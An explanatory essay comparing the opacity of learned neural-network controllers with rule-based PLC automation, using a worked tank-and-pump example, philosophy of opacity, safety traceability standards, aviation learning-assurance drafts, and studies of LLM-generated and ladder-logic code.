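# Do Learned Controllers Add a New Kind of Opacity to Rule-Based Automation?

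## What is being compared, and what does "opaque" mean?

A controller is a device or program that reads measurements and sets valves, pumps, switches or steering. For most of the history of automation, people have decided in advance what each reading should lead to. Older factories built those decisions into the wiring of relay panels, so changing the process meant rewiring the panel. General Motors asked for an electronic replacement in 1968, and the next year Bedford Associates built the first programmable logic controller (PLC), a type of rugged industrial computer that now runs most plant automation. The traditional PLC language, ladder logic, is a graphical notation that resembles a relay wiring diagram, so technicians could read and write programs without first learning a general-purpose programming language.

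All of this is rule-based automation, meaning control whose logic people wrote as explicit conditions, formulas and sequences. In a learned controller, nobody writes that logic. Engineers pick a general form, usually a neural network, and a training procedure uses data or a simulation to set the numbers inside it, called weights. The resulting mapping from what the controller observes to what it does is its policy. The usual complaint is that people can see why a rule-based controller acts as it does but not why a learned one does.

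Rule-based and learned controllers look much alike when they run. A PLC reads its inputs, executes its program, writes its outputs and starts again, typically every few tens of milliseconds. *State-Space Model-Enabled Reinforcement Learning for Magnetic Configuration Control on EXL-50U* (2026) describes a trained network that runs in a similar loop in the control system of a fusion device. Every millisecond, the system reads magnetic signals, feeds three numbers to the network and scales the network's six outputs into voltage commands for the magnet coils. The network takes an average of 0.056 milliseconds of each cycle. Petricek (2020), in *Is deep learning a new kind of programming*, argues that written and trained programs differ little in execution, since both are long sequences of instructions that a machine carries out deterministically. He says the differences lie in how people make,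 understand and verify them.

### One pump, two listings

Take a tank that fills from a pipe and a pump that empties it. The pump should start when the level rises above 80% and stop when it falls below 20%. In structured text, a textual PLC language, the rule takes five lines:

```
IF level > 80 THEN
    pump := TRUE;
ELSIF level < 20 THEN
    pump := FALSE;
END_IF;
```

A reader with modest training can learn a good deal from this program. Both thresholds are visible, each next to its action. An engineer who wants the pump to start at 75% can change one number and know that the stopping level stays the same. Between 20% and 80%, neither condition holds and the pump stays on or off as it was, which is easy to miss. That gap keeps the motor from switching on and off every few seconds, but neither this purpose nor the reason for choosing 80 over 85 appears in the code. If the level sensor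 fails and reads zero, the program switches the pump off while the tank goes on filling. From the code alone, nobody can tell whether the engineer left that case to a separate interlock (a fixed rule that blocks or forces an action to prevent harm) or never thought of it.

Teaching and research examples are similar. *Process Mining of Programmable Logic Controllers* (2019) uses a simulated 100-gallon tank and a ladder program that opens and closes the valves. Sensors at levels 90, 50 and 10 report only whether liquid has reached them.

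A network for the same pump needs two inputs, the level *x* as a fraction and *r*, which is 1 if the pump is running and 0 if it is not. It needs *r* because the level alone does not determine what to do at 50%. Each of eight hidden units computes a weighted sum of the two inputs, adds a constant called a bias, and replaces a negative result with zero: *h* = max(0, *ax* + *br* + *c*). The output *y* is a weighted sum of the eight results plus one last bias, and the pump runs when *y* is above zero. Three numbers for each hidden unit, eight output weights and the final bias give the network 33 parameters.

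Training starts from random values for all 33. The simplest method copies an existing rule. An engineer collects many readings together with what the rule did at each, and the training program computes a loss *L*, a single number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the recorded actions. An algorithm called backpropagation then works out, for every weight and bias *θ*, how fast *L* would change if *θ* moved a little, and the program shifts each one a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

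*θ* ← *θ* − *η* · ∂*L*/∂*θ*

Here *η* is the step size. The program repeats this until the loss stops falling. *Integrating process design and control using reinforcement learning* (2021) uses this kind of copying as a first stage, in which the learned controller imitates a simple conventional one.

Reinforcement learning does without the model. The network acts, usually in simulation, and a reward function scores the results. *Control Synthesis with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a simple version of this loop for balancing a pendulum on a cart. At each step, the network takes in the current state and outputs two numbers that define a normal distribution, from which the program draws the action, a motor voltage. The trial ends when the state no longer meets the criteria for continuing. The program then discounts the rewards and updates the weights and biases with one step of backpropagation.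 For the pump, an engineer might write a large penalty for overflow and a small one for each motor start, without having to specify the numbers 80 and 20.

The table shows one set of 33 numbers that works. They were calculated by hand as an illustration, not produced by training, but trained weights look no tidier.

| Hidden unit | Weight on level | Weight on pump state | Bias | Output weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
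| 1 | 1.3 | 0.7 | −0.9 | 1.2 |
| 2 | −1.1 | −0.6 | 0.8 | −0.9 |
| 3 | 0.9 | −0.4 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| 4 | −0.5 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| 5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.3 | 0.8 |
| 6 | −0.8 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 7 | 0.4 | −0.9 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| 8 | −0.7 | −0.2 | −0.1 | 0.3 |

At a level of 50% with the pump off, only units 2, 3 and 7 have nonzero outputs (0.25, 0.65 and 0.30). Their weighted sum is 0.35. Adding the final bias of −1.1 gives *y* = −0.75, so the pump stays off. At the same level with the pump running, *y* is +0.59, so it keeps running.

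Neither 80 nor 20 appears in the table, and a reader learns very little by just looking at it but much more by working through the numbers. Unit 8 never produces anything because none of its terms is ever positive, so four of the 33 numbers have no effect. Levels from 0 to 100% in steps of 0.1 percentage points, with the pump on and off, make 2,002 cases. Running them all in a spreadsheet shows what the controller does across its whole range, including that it starts the pump just above 79% and stops it just below 20%.

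Changing it is more awkward. Raising the final bias to −0.98 lowers the starting level to about 75%, but it also lowers the stopping level to about 11%. An engineer who studies the table longer will find that unit 7 responds only when the pump is off, and that raising its output weight from 0.4 to 0.7 moves only the starting level. That edit exists by luck, because nothing in the method guarantees that a unit will correspond to something an engineer wants to adjust. The eight rows could also be put in any of 40,320 orders without affecting the pump. The behaviour is no more complicated than before. The formula *x* + 0.6*r* − 0.8, with the pump running whenever the result is positive, does the same job with three numbers, but nothing in ordinary training favours that short form.

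No plant needs a neural network for a task like this. *Robust nonlinear set-point control with reinforcement learning* (2023) trained a policy in simulation and ran it on a real pair of cascaded tanks, but stresses that it does not recommend learning for such an easy process. Its argument for learning is based on controlling acidity in a wastewater plant, where conventional control falls short. *Aiding reinforcement learning for set point control* (2023), which also used water tanks as a test bed, found that standard learning methods did better when they started from a roughly tuned proportional rule, in which the pump voltage depends linearly on the error in the level.

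Controllers for harder problems are bigger. In *Control-Informed Reinforcement Learning for Chemical Processes* (2024), a network that controlled a process on its own needed three layers of 128 units, while one with a conventional control formula built into the policy needed three layers of 16. The larger network has 33,024 weights and biases between its three layers alone, about a thousand times the pump controller's 33.

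A learned controller can still be readable. *Trustworthy AI for Process Automation on a Chylla-Haase Polymerization Reactor* (2021) used genetic programming, which breeds and selects small programs, to find a control formula made only of building blocks already in the plant's control system. The search scored candidates on both control error and complexity, and a domain expert picked a compromise. The result is a short piece of ordinary control code. The paper claims that experts can fully understand and adjust it, which it calls impossible with a black-box policy. This is the paper's own assessment, and the tests used a simulation model, but engineers do read code of this kind. The pump network is hard to read because it is a mass of small sums, and training is only part of how it got that way.

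### Opaque to whom, and when

Most later writers start from the definition that the philosopher of science Paul Humphreys gave in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (2009). He calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know all the elements of the process that matter for knowledge of its result. Which elements matter depends on the kind of process and sometimes on the person. For example, one mathematician needs to see a step in a proof that another finds too trivial to write down. Opacity is therefore a relation between a process and a person, and it can change over time. The pump network is opaque to a reader who has just been handed the table and much less so to the same reader an hour later.

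Humphreys also defined a stronger notion. A process is *essentially* opaque to someone if, given the kind of being they are, they could not know all its relevant elements. He had in mind computer simulations, which are programs that people wrote. He argued that their computations are so fast and complex that no person or group can in practice reproduce or understand them, and he dated this change to the 1940s. If he is right, essential opacity existed long before learned controllers.

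What anyone can do about opacity depends on its source. In *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016), Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources. The first is secrecy, as when a vendor withholds its code. The second is lack of skill, when the person looking at the code cannot read it. The third is the scale and mathematics of machine learning, where optimisation over very many dimensions does not match the way people reason. The first two can affect a ladder program as easily as a neural network. *On Epistemic Opacity in Computing and the Division of Labor*, an essay on the history of the idea, criticises Burrell for never defining opacity itself and treats her third kind as a variant of Humphreys' notion. The two accounts fit together well enough, since Humphreys defines opacity and Burrell identifies its causes.

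A person can also know a program in one way without knowing it in others. Kathleen Creel distinguishes three forms of this knowledge in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*. Functional transparency is knowing which algorithm the program carries out. Structural transparency is knowing how the code implements that algorithm, which takes more than being able to read the lines. Run transparency is knowing what happened in a particular run, on actual hardware with actual data.

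The five lines of the written pump rule give a competent reader functional and structural transparency, but not run transparency. If the tank overflowed on Tuesday night, the reader would need a log of the sensor readings and the pump's state to find out why, and the network's owner would need the same log. Faults can also arise below the level of the program. In Creel's example of a balloon-borne telescope, cosmic rays can corrupt stored data by flipping bits, which studying the algorithm would not reveal.

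The pump network can be transparent in one form and opaque in another. Anyone can step through its arithmetic, so in one sense its structure is open. Creel grants this for small networks generally, but points out that in all but the smallest, an observer can trace every unit and still be unable to say how much each one contributed, or to predict the result without doing the trace. She also notes that "the algorithm" of a learned system can mean either the one that does the training or the one that training produces. An engineer can know the first perfectly, including the update formula above, and have no usable description of the second.

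She also finds problems in written code. Large climate models accumulate kludges, local fixes that make a program work for no principled reason, and these can leave even competent programmers unsure what algorithm the whole program now carries out. Cosmologists also found previously unknown coding errors when they compared two standard packages that were supposed to compute the same thing.

### Four claims and a test

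People who see a sharp break between the two kinds of controller usually base it on four claims. The first is about intent, that each part of a rule-based program is supposed to exist for a reason. Good practice is to maintain traceability, meaning recorded links in both directions between each requirement and the code and tests that meet it. Petricek makes a weaker and more defensible claim, that for any line of an ordinary program there should be someone who knows, or once knew, why it is there. He says that accounting for a single weight would mean going back through the entire learning process.

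Another claim is that an engineer can understand a rule-based program by reading it line by line, while reading a network gives them only numbers. Petricek, drawing on a paper by Florian Boge and Paul Grünke, also argues that the number of paths data can take through a network multiplies with every layer. The pump network has eight paths from each input to the output, while a network with three layers of 128 units has about 2.1 million.

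The claim about failure is that an investigator can trace a wrong output to the condition that caused it in rule-based code, but not in a network. The last claim is about stability. Someone who edits one rule, as in the change from 80 to 75, knows what stays the same, whereas retraining (running training again, on new data or with new settings) can change every weight and alter behaviour that nobody meant to change.

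These claims concern practice as well as mathematics, so comparing an ideal rule-based program with a real network would not settle them. Most plants don't run on a five-line rule written by a conscientious author. In a fair comparison, an investigator has, for both kinds of controller, every requirement, drawing, change record and training log that anyone could have kept. She also has full access to code, weights and data, help from the best specialists, and as much time as a serious accident inquiry takes. If she can then learn everything about the learned controller that she could learn about a rule-based one, the original opacity came from secrecy or from neglect, such as a failure to keep records, train staff or pay for the time needed. Only a difference that remains under these conditions counts as a new kind of opacity.

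The time allowed must be generous but finite. With unlimited time, a person could trace any program, including a network. Creel makes the same objection to definitions that rely on what is possible in principle, because checking some programs would take longer than a human life. The systems must also be similar in size, since comparing 33,000 weights with five lines of code would show only that large things are harder to understand than small ones. Some philosophers argue that deep learning is opaque in a unique way, and this test can challenge such claims.

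In the pump example, the network's two thresholds look hidden until someone runs 2,002 cases, so that opacity was a matter of effort. The 80 in the written rule had a reason, which a memo may have recorded before it was lost through neglect. If training had set the 0.7 that multiplies unit 4, no memo could ever have given an engineer's reason for it. The lack of such a reason may not matter much when an engineer can check every case, but it could matter a good deal for a controller with 33,000 weights and more possible inputs than anyone can run through.

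## Does rule-based logic trace back to stated requirements, and does a learned controller have any design intent?

The written pump rule contains the number 80 but not the reason for it. Safety standards exist partly to make sure that someone records the reason and links it to the line of code. Aviation authorities accept one such standard, DO-178C, as a basis for approving software aboard aircraft. IEC 61508 is the general standard for electronic safety systems in industry, and the standards for process plants and machinery build on it. DO-178C and IEC 61508 both describe a chain from hazard to requirement, design, code and test that an auditor can follow in either direction.

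### One rule, from hazard to test

Suppose the tank holds 10 cubic metres of a corrosive liquid. The inflow is usually 5 cubic metres an hour and never more than 12, and the pump removes 15. The analysis starts with the hazard that the tank could overflow and burn someone. To prevent this, the engineers require that the level never exceed 90%.

The designer then works back from 90%. The level sensor can be wrong by 3 percentage points. The pump takes up to two minutes to reach full flow, and at the highest inflow the level rises 2 points a minute, so it can rise 4 points in that time. Subtracting both leaves 83, which the designer rounds down to 80. A programmer writes `IF level > 80`, and a tester fills the tank at 12 cubic metres an hour and checks that the level peaks below 90%.

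An auditor who follows the links forwards, from hazard to code, can find failures that no requirement, line or test covers, such as a level sensor that fails and reads zero. Following the links backwards turns up code that no stated requirement explains. The stopping level of 20%, for example, does nothing to prevent an overflow, so it needs a different requirement, such as keeping the pump from running dry. DO-178C lets developers add "derived" requirements, which arise during design and have no higher-level parent, but developers must report these to the people who assess the safety of the whole system.

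How thoroughly developers must trace and test code depends on the harm a failure could do. DO-178C grades software from level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to level E, where it would have no effect on safety. At levels A to C, developers must trace source code to detailed requirements. They must also run tests derived from the requirements and record which parts of the code those tests execute. If the tests never execute a part, a requirement or a test is missing, or the code should not be there.

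IEC 61508 recommends tracing in both directions at the lower two of its four safety integrity levels and highly recommends it at the upper two, but it covers only the parts of a plant that people rely on for safety. Many plants would fit the tank with a separate high-level switch that shuts off the inflow, and engineers would claim the safety credit for that switch. The five-line pump rule might then never be traced.

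### What the records look like

Even where the standards apply, the chain often has gaps. *Mind the Gap* (Rempel et al., 2014) used the guidelines for several safety-critical industries to model which documents a project should have and which should link to which, then compared these models with the records of seven safety-critical projects. None fully conformed to its own guidelines. The sample is small and the criterion is strict, because a single missing path is enough to fail. Still, an investigator can't assume that the chain is complete, even in projects that have to show one, though the finding does not mean that the software was unsafe or that most of its code lacked a reason.

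Makers of ordinary factory machines face much less scrutiny. In *Semi-automatic assessment of lack of control code documentation in automated production systems*, Dong, Vogel-Heuser and Neumann (2023) analysed a questionnaire sent to German-speaking engineers through newsletters and web pages. Of the 322 companies that started it, 146 finished, and 61 of those were machine or plant makers. One question was about when engineers in each discipline get a functional description, which explains what the machine is supposed to do.

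| When the functional description is available | Software | Electrical and electronics | Mechanical |
|---|---|---|---|
| When design begins | 9% | 13% | 13% |
| Often late | 28% | 29% | 25% |
| At milestones | 25% | 31% | 25% |
| The engineer has to request it | 20% | 8% | 13% |
| The engineer has to collect details from the customer | 3% | 4% | 3% |
| Not applicable | 15% | 15% | 20% |

In 51% of companies, software engineers get the description late or have to find the information themselves, compared with 41% for each of the other two disciplines. Companies with more than 1,000 employees did best and those with 50 to 250 did worst. Nearly all the companies have coding guidelines, but 80% use their own and only 10% use those of PLCopen, an industry association. Only 21% said their in-house software guidelines contain precise instructions.

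The companies volunteered and reported on themselves, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. Late documentation is still better than none. But if a requirement is written after the code, a link between them shows only that they agree, not that the programmer wrote the code because of the requirement.

Code also changes after it leaves the office. Dong and colleagues quote an example in which an engineer starting up a machine at a customer's site finds that the routine for a pneumatic cylinder has no error handling. She should ask the author of the library function to add it, but she can't edit the library herself and has a deadline, so she writes the error handling into the application code and doesn't document it. The fix has a good reason, but only she knows it, and it may eventually be lost.

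More comments in the code would help only if they gave reasons. The paper proposes a risk score for poor documentation that rates comments by their presence and form, assuming that more comments make software easier to understand. A comment reading "start pump above 80%" would improve the score without explaining to the next engineer why the number is 80. For the comparison with learned controllers, all of these gaps count as neglect, because someone could have closed each one by writing down what they knew.

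### Do the reasons die with the team?

*Programming as Theory Building* (Naur, 1985) argues that the main product of programming is a "theory" in the programmers' heads, and that code and documents are secondary and not enough on their own. Naur takes the word from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. Someone who has a theory in this sense can do a thing and also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. Programmers who have the theory of a program know what each part corresponds to in the world, why it is the way it is, and how to fit in a change that nobody foresaw.

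In one of Naur's two cases, a group that had written a compiler (a program that translates code into machine instructions) gave it to another group that wanted to extend it. The second group had the annotated code, long written discussions of the design and access to the original group, but several of its major proposals ignored facilities that the documents described at length and instead added patches that would have destroyed the structure. The original group spotted the problem instantly each time and suggested simple alternatives. Other programmers later took over the extended compiler without that help, and after about ten years the original structure was still visible, but the additions had made it useless.

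The other case is closer to plant control. A company sold a system of about 200,000 lines of code for monitoring industrial production and adapted it to each site. The company's fault-finders had worked on the system since its design, and they relied almost entirely on what they knew and on the annotated code. Programmers at the customers' sites had full documentation and training, yet regularly got stuck on problems that the fault-finders solved easily.

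Naur concludes from this that a program dies when the team that holds its theory breaks up, even if the program keeps running and producing useful results. He calls rebuilding the theory from documents alone "strictly impossible" and suggests that a new team is usually better off writing a new program.

Naur's cases are weak evidence. They come from his own experience or from people close to the events, and nothing rules out simpler explanations, such as the second compiler group reading the documents carelessly. Naur complains in the same paper that nobody has tested programming methods with controlled experiments, and his own view has the same weakness. The compiler case can also count against his view, because the relevant facilities were in the documents. It shows that readers can fail to use a written explanation, but not that nobody could have written one.

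Naur's argument for the stronger claim is that changing a program well takes judgement. The programmer has to see how a new demand resembles what the program already does, and Naur holds that no list of rules can capture such resemblances. He may well be right, but "90, minus 3 for the sensor, minus 4 for the pump" is not a judgement of that kind, and a memo can preserve it for decades. An accident investigator mostly needs reasons like this one, while an engineer planning a major extension also needs that judgement.

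The pump rule also gives some idea of how much a newcomer can recover without a memo. An engineer who knows the tank can redo the sum and see that 80 leaves a sensible margin. The distance between 80 and 20 is harder. It limits how often the motor starts, but that does not explain its size. If the pump removes *p* cubic metres an hour from a tank of volume *V*, the inflow is *q* and the gap is a fraction *Δ* of the tank, one cycle of filling and emptying lasts

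*VΔ*/*q* + *VΔ*/(*p* − *q*) hours.

The cycle is shortest when *q* is half of *p*, which gives *p*/(4*VΔ*) starts an hour. If the manufacturer allows six starts an hour, this tank needs a gap of only about 6 points, but the rule has 60. Perhaps the operators wanted long, steady runs, or perhaps someone copied the 20 from another site. Physics rules out some explanations, but several remain possible. This fits Naur's milder claim that a revived theory may differ from the original.

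His argument applies to learned controllers too. The people who train a network have a theory of the task, the simulator and the reward, and that theory is lost when they leave. But no one ever had a theory of the weights. Except in cases like kludges, someone who inherits a dead program can usually assume that a puzzling line had a purpose and look for it, but a single weight has no such purpose to find.

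### Where a learned controller keeps its intent

A learned controller still has some design intent. Its engineers decide what it should achieve, and they express most of their decisions in the objective, the data, the simulator and the operating limits.

People write the objective that a learned controller is trained on. Suppose an engineer trains the pump network by reinforcement learning, with a penalty of 1,000 for an overflow and 1 for each motor start. If a pump starts at 80% and stops at 20%, then at the usual inflow the level takes 1.2 hours to rise between those limits and 0.6 to fall, so the pump starts about 13.3 times a day. Starting at 90% instead would cut this to about 11.4, saving 1.9 penalty points a day. Leaving discounting aside, training will therefore favour the higher level unless it causes more than 0.0019 extra overflows a day, or one in about 525 days. By choosing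 1,000 and 1, the engineer has made that trade, perhaps without seeing it in this form. ACAS X, an aircraft collision avoidance system, also gets its logic from a cost function that people wrote.

The engineer's other decisions, including how to simulate the tank, matter just as much. If the simulated sensor is always right and the simulated inflow never exceeds 12 cubic metres an hour, the tank will not overflow even when the pump starts at 95%, because the level rises only 4 more points before the pump reaches full flow. Training will then push the starting level up. The designer of the written rule allowed for sensor error by subtracting 3 from 90, while the designer of the learned controller has to put a 3-point error into the simulator. An auditor can check for either allowance, and tracing should find the gap if a requirement mentions sensor error but the simulator has none.

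A network trained to copy an existing rule inherits whatever reasons the rule had, as far as the copy is accurate. The pump network's slightly lower starting level still satisfies the requirement to stay below 90%. Operating limits are the most conventional of the four. Engineers specify the conditions in which the network may act, and an interlock or a simpler controller takes over outside them. They can record the reasons for these choices in the usual way.

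A learned controller has no design intent for its individual parts. Engineers don't choose every number in conventional control either, and often let an automatic procedure tune a controller's gain, the number that sets how strongly a valve responds to an error. The only explanation for a gain of 2.37 rather than 2.4 is that the procedure settled there. But someone decided that there should be a gain and what it should do, whereas no one chose a role for a trained weight.

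The lack of a requirement for each weight matters most when auditors look for behaviour that nobody wanted. A line in a traced program is suspicious if it has no requirement behind it, but auditors can't judge a network's weights this way because no weight has its own requirement. Checking which code the tests execute doesn't help much either. In the pump network, four tests, with the tank empty and full and the pump on and off, take every hidden unit through every state that any input can produce. A strict auditor would ask the developers to remove unit 8, which never produces anything, but the tests don't show where the pump starts. The written rule would also pass this kind of check easily, but a tester can see the 80 in it and try levels just above and just below.

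Running every case makes up for this in the pump network. But a network with dozens of inputs could have learned an unrequested response to some rare combination of readings, and a reviewer couldn't find it by looking for a line of code that traces to no requirement.

### Learning assurance

Aviation standards bodies have accepted that a learned model's internal design can't be traced to requirements in the usual way. SAE International and EUROCAE, which write technical standards for the industry, have a joint committee on machine learning. In *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of slides for a meeting with the US regulator, the committee says existing approval methods rely on engineers working from requirements, people designing software for other people to understand, and source code that traces to functional requirements. With machine learning, the committee says, the machine develops the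 low-level design, which people can't directly understand or trace to functional needs. The committee had already published a gap analysis, SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, to establish how and why existing standards "cannot be reliably used" for AI in critical systems.

The proposed replacement is learning assurance. According to Aviation Today's *EASA Awaits Industry Feedback* (2021), the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) introduced the idea to shift the effort to the data and the training. EASA saw the main difficulty as guaranteeing that a model trained on samples would also perform adequately on unseen operational data. Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V, with requirements and design down one side, code at the bottom and testing up the other side. EASA draws a W, which is two Vs in a row. In the first V, developers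 set requirements for the data as well as the function, collect and check the data, train the model and verify it. In the second, they turn the trained model into software for the real hardware and verify that too.

In a paper for a conference of civil aviation directors, EASA (2026) acknowledges that developers may not be able to describe a model's behaviour fully by breaking down requirements, as they do for conventional systems. It asks instead for evidence such as robustness tests, in-service monitoring, version control, and controls on how developers select and label data. For the pump, that would mean requiring training runs to include sensor errors of up to 3 points and inflows of up to 12 cubic metres an hour, recording the reward and the exact simulator version, and keeping a separate set of test cases.

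Testers of a learned controller rely on test cases for much of the assurance they used to get from reading the code, and this evidence is statistical. Suppose they draw 3,000 independent cases at random from the expected operating conditions and the controller handles all of them correctly. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of that result is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.001. The testers can then be 95% confident that the controller fails in fewer than one case in a thousand, as long as the cases it meets in service resemble the ones they drew. Much of the effort therefore goes into data. The MLEAP research project, on which EASA (2024) published a final report, studied how to show that data are representative and that a model generalises and is robust.

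SAE International and EUROCAE explicitly treat safety in machine learning as reaching performance thresholds with an accepted level of error. This approach no longer tries to account for each part of the controller. Hazards still trace to requirements and requirements to tests, but links to data and training records replace the link to the code.

Most of this is still in draft. EASA's second concept paper, from March 2024, covers systems that assist people or work with them, and EASA says it is not definitive guidance. In June, EASA (2026) proposed a third version that adds reinforcement learning and advanced automation, and took comments until 12 August. In November 2025 the agency also proposed formal specifications for trustworthy AI, which it presents as a response to the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act. Bailey (2025), in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, reported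 that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply them to the regulations for each area of aviation. EASA's September paper does not include that second proposal in its list of recent work.

The industry standard is also late. The joint committee's first ballot drew about 1,800 comments, and the committee was aiming to publish in June 2026. In October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists the standard as a draft, with a target of 31 December. The first issue will cover only supervised learning (training on examples with known answers) with weights that stay fixed in service, and only functions whose failure would be no worse than major, which ranks below hazardous and catastrophic. The committee has left reinforcement learning for a later issue, and EUROCAE expects an analysis of the gaps in June 2027. The first issue could in principle cover a network on an aircraft that copied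 a written pump rule, but not one that learned the same behaviour by trial and error in a simulator.

Industry outside aviation is at a similar stage. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 advises against using artificial intelligence for fault correction at the upper three of its four integrity levels. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on AI and functional safety, divides AI technology into three classes. Developers can follow current functional safety standards for the first class. They can't for the second, but they can still identify the properties that matter and find other ways to show them. No known method is enough for the third. The report only offers guidance, but ISO and IEC have since begun drafting a specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, that would set requirements.

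All these schemes depend on records, so they can fail through neglect, as the older ones can. A company that keeps a controller's weights but loses the reward function and the simulator also loses most of the controller's design intent.

### Readable code with no author behind it

Language models now write PLC programs in ordinary structured text. Any PLC programmer can read the code, but unlike in hand-written programs, no person chose each line for a reason.

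Kersting and Benndorf (2026) review several such systems in *From Code Generator to Engineering Companion*. LLM4PLC feeds the results of a compiler, a grammar checker and formal verification back to the model, which raised the success rate on a manufacturing test bed from 47% to 72%. Agents4PLC produced verifiable code at a rate of 68% on easy tasks and 42.3% on medium ones, in a set of only 23 tasks. Spec2Control draws control diagrams from written descriptions of how a plant should behave. It got 98.6% of the connections right across 65 test cases and cut engineering effort by 94 to 96%. These figures measure different things on different tasks, so they give little indication of which system is best.

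Kersting and Benndorf's system is an assistant for a small sorting machine that pushes coloured metal discs off a conveyor belt. They gave it the list of inputs and outputs, the signal names and the existing code, but this was not enough. They also had to explain where the magazines stand, which sensor signal means that a magazine is loaded, and that the belt carries discs to the right, past the actuators in a certain order. These facts describe how the program maps onto the world, which is the first kind of knowledge that Naur thought documents leave out. Kersting and Benndorf were able to write them down once they noticed they were missing.

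The assistant has four levels of access. It can give advice, display code, compile it and send it to the controller. The engineer has to start each step beyond advice, which keeps a person in charge of what reaches the machine but does not ensure that she understands the code. In the demonstration, she asks for a sequence of discs, compiles the result and deploys it. Successful compilation shows that the code follows the language's rules, but the researchers have not yet measured whether it does the right thing, which they say would need tests with real hardware or expert review.

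When a language model writes the code, an engineer can still link the request to a requirement, link each line to the part of the request it implements, and look for lines that implement none of it. Traceability standards mostly concern whether the code and the requirement correspond, and a reviewer can establish this whoever wrote the code. Companies were also generating control code automatically before language models. In a survey by Dong and colleagues, 38% of firms used requirements documents as a source for generating software. With a conventional generator, though, someone designed the templates and can explain them.

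Machine-written code can mislead readers because it looks as if it had an author. If a model writes `IF level > 80` and the request didn't mention a level, the 80 may be there only because similar programs often contain it. A reader who finds it five years later will assume that an engineer worked it out from the sensor error and the pump's starting time, and may rely on a margin that no one ever calculated. A table of weights doesn't mislead readers in this way. The problem is easy to fix for a rule this short. A reviewer can subtract the allowances for sensor error and starting time from 90, find that 80 is safe, and record the calculation next to the line as an after-the-fact justification.

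## Is rule-based control code read, and is it understood when it is?

If the memo explaining a threshold is lost, the engineer who inherits the plant can still read the program line by line. But the code may go unread, because reading it takes time that the plant's managers may not want to pay for. An engineer who does read it may still misunderstand it, because understanding depends on how the lines affect each other as well as on what each one means.

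The pump rule shows the difference. In ladder logic, it fits on a single rung:

```
|   level > 80           level < 20         pump   |
|------] [-------+----------]/[-------------( )----|
|     pump       |                                 |
|------] [-------+                                 |
```

The pump runs when an unbroken line of closed contacts joins the left edge to the pump symbol on the right. A plain contact closes when its condition is true. A contact with a slash, called normally closed, closes when its condition is false. The rung therefore runs the pump if the level is above 80 or the pump is already running, as long as the level is not below 20. The five lines of structured text do the same thing.

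Suppose someone added another rung, 200 rungs further down, that switches the same pump from a manual button. A PLC works through its rungs in order and writes its outputs at the end, so the later rung always overrides the first. The first rung still looks like a correct pump rule, but it no longer controls the pump. A reader could understand every rung and still be wrong about what the program does.

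### Who reads control code?

Nobody seems to have published a count of how often plants review their control code after commissioning, when engineers start up a machine and hand it over, so the nearest evidence is indirect. *Quality Assessment Procedure for IEC 61131-3-based Control Software* (Fischer, 2022) reports that machine and plant makers still reuse software mostly by copying an old project and modifying it, and that the resulting code rarely follows strict guidelines. Someone who copies a project has to read the parts she changes but can leave the rest unread. Fischer also reports that static analysis, which means examining code with a tool without running it, is not yet common in this industry. *Towards establishing formal verification and inductive code synthesis in the PLC domain* (Weiß, White and colleagues, 2021) describes old code for programmable logic controllers as often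 hard to understand, which makes changes laborious and risky.

These remarks come from the introductions to two works that go on to propose a remedy, and neither work measures how much the code is read. The remarks would be consistent with a plant that reviews its code every year and with one that has not opened it since commissioning.

People read control code when a machine stops. A maintenance technician connects a laptop to the PLC and watches the ladder program run, with the closed contacts highlighted on the screen. If the pump won't start when the tank level reaches 85%, he finds its rung and sees where the highlighted line breaks off. It might break off at the contact for a low-level float switch, so he goes to the tank and finds the switch jammed. He may have read only two of the program's thousands of rungs.

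This is everyday practice in factories, and it's an advantage of ladder logic. The technician only wants to know why one output is off at this moment, the kind of knowledge Creel calls run transparency. He can follow the name of each contact to another rung or to a physical device. The same screen for the pump network would show eight numbers changing with the level, and he couldn't work out from any of them where to look next.

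The live display may look normal if the fault has cleared by the time a technician connects the laptop. He could also fix jammed switches for years without reviewing the program or noticing that a rung elsewhere has no effect. Data on how often technicians find faults with the live display, or how long it takes them, are as hard to find as counts of code reviews.

### Ten small diagrams

*Language impact on productivity for industrial end users* (Fronchetti, Ritschel and colleagues, 2022) reports a test of whether engineers understand ladder logic. The researchers emailed about 2,000 employees of a multinational engineering group and got 175 complete responses, mostly from engineers. Only 66 respondents had used ladder logic before, and only six were technicians.

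All respondents watched a video tutorial of four minutes and twenty seconds and then answered ten questions. In five of them, respondents saw a diagram and chose from five answers about when its output would switch on. In the other five, they saw a small automation problem with a table of the required behaviour and picked the diagram that solved it from eight options. The researchers counted the second task as writing, although respondents did not draw any diagrams.

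Fifty-two people answered all ten questions correctly, so about 70% failed. The researchers based this pass mark on job interviews for programmers, where a candidate who misses one very basic question is likely to be rejected.

The result depends heavily on the pass mark, which was ten out of ten. The average score was 8.5, and 10% to 25% of respondents missed each question. If everyone had the same 15% chance of missing each question, only about 20% (0.85¹⁰) would get all ten right. The real pass rate was somewhat higher because the mistakes were concentrated in some people. Even someone who misreads one diagram in twenty would fail such a test 40% of the time. With a pass mark of nine, about 65% of the respondents would have passed.

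Fronchetti and colleagues reject the objection that their standard was too high. They argue that engineers are meticulous, and that anyone who made one mistake in every ten ladder programs could never program a real system. But real programmers run their code and correct it when it fails. The respondents had a picture, a list of answers and probably little reason to check an emailed survey twice.

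Respondents averaged 87.8% on the reading questions and 81.9% on the writing ones. Most had never used the language before watching a four-minute video, so the reading score is quite a good result for the notation. They had the most trouble with negation, averaging 81.3% on questions with normally closed contacts, like the one in the pump rung, and 93.2% on the others. People who already knew ladder logic did only slightly better than the rest, so unfamiliarity alone does not explain the mistakes.

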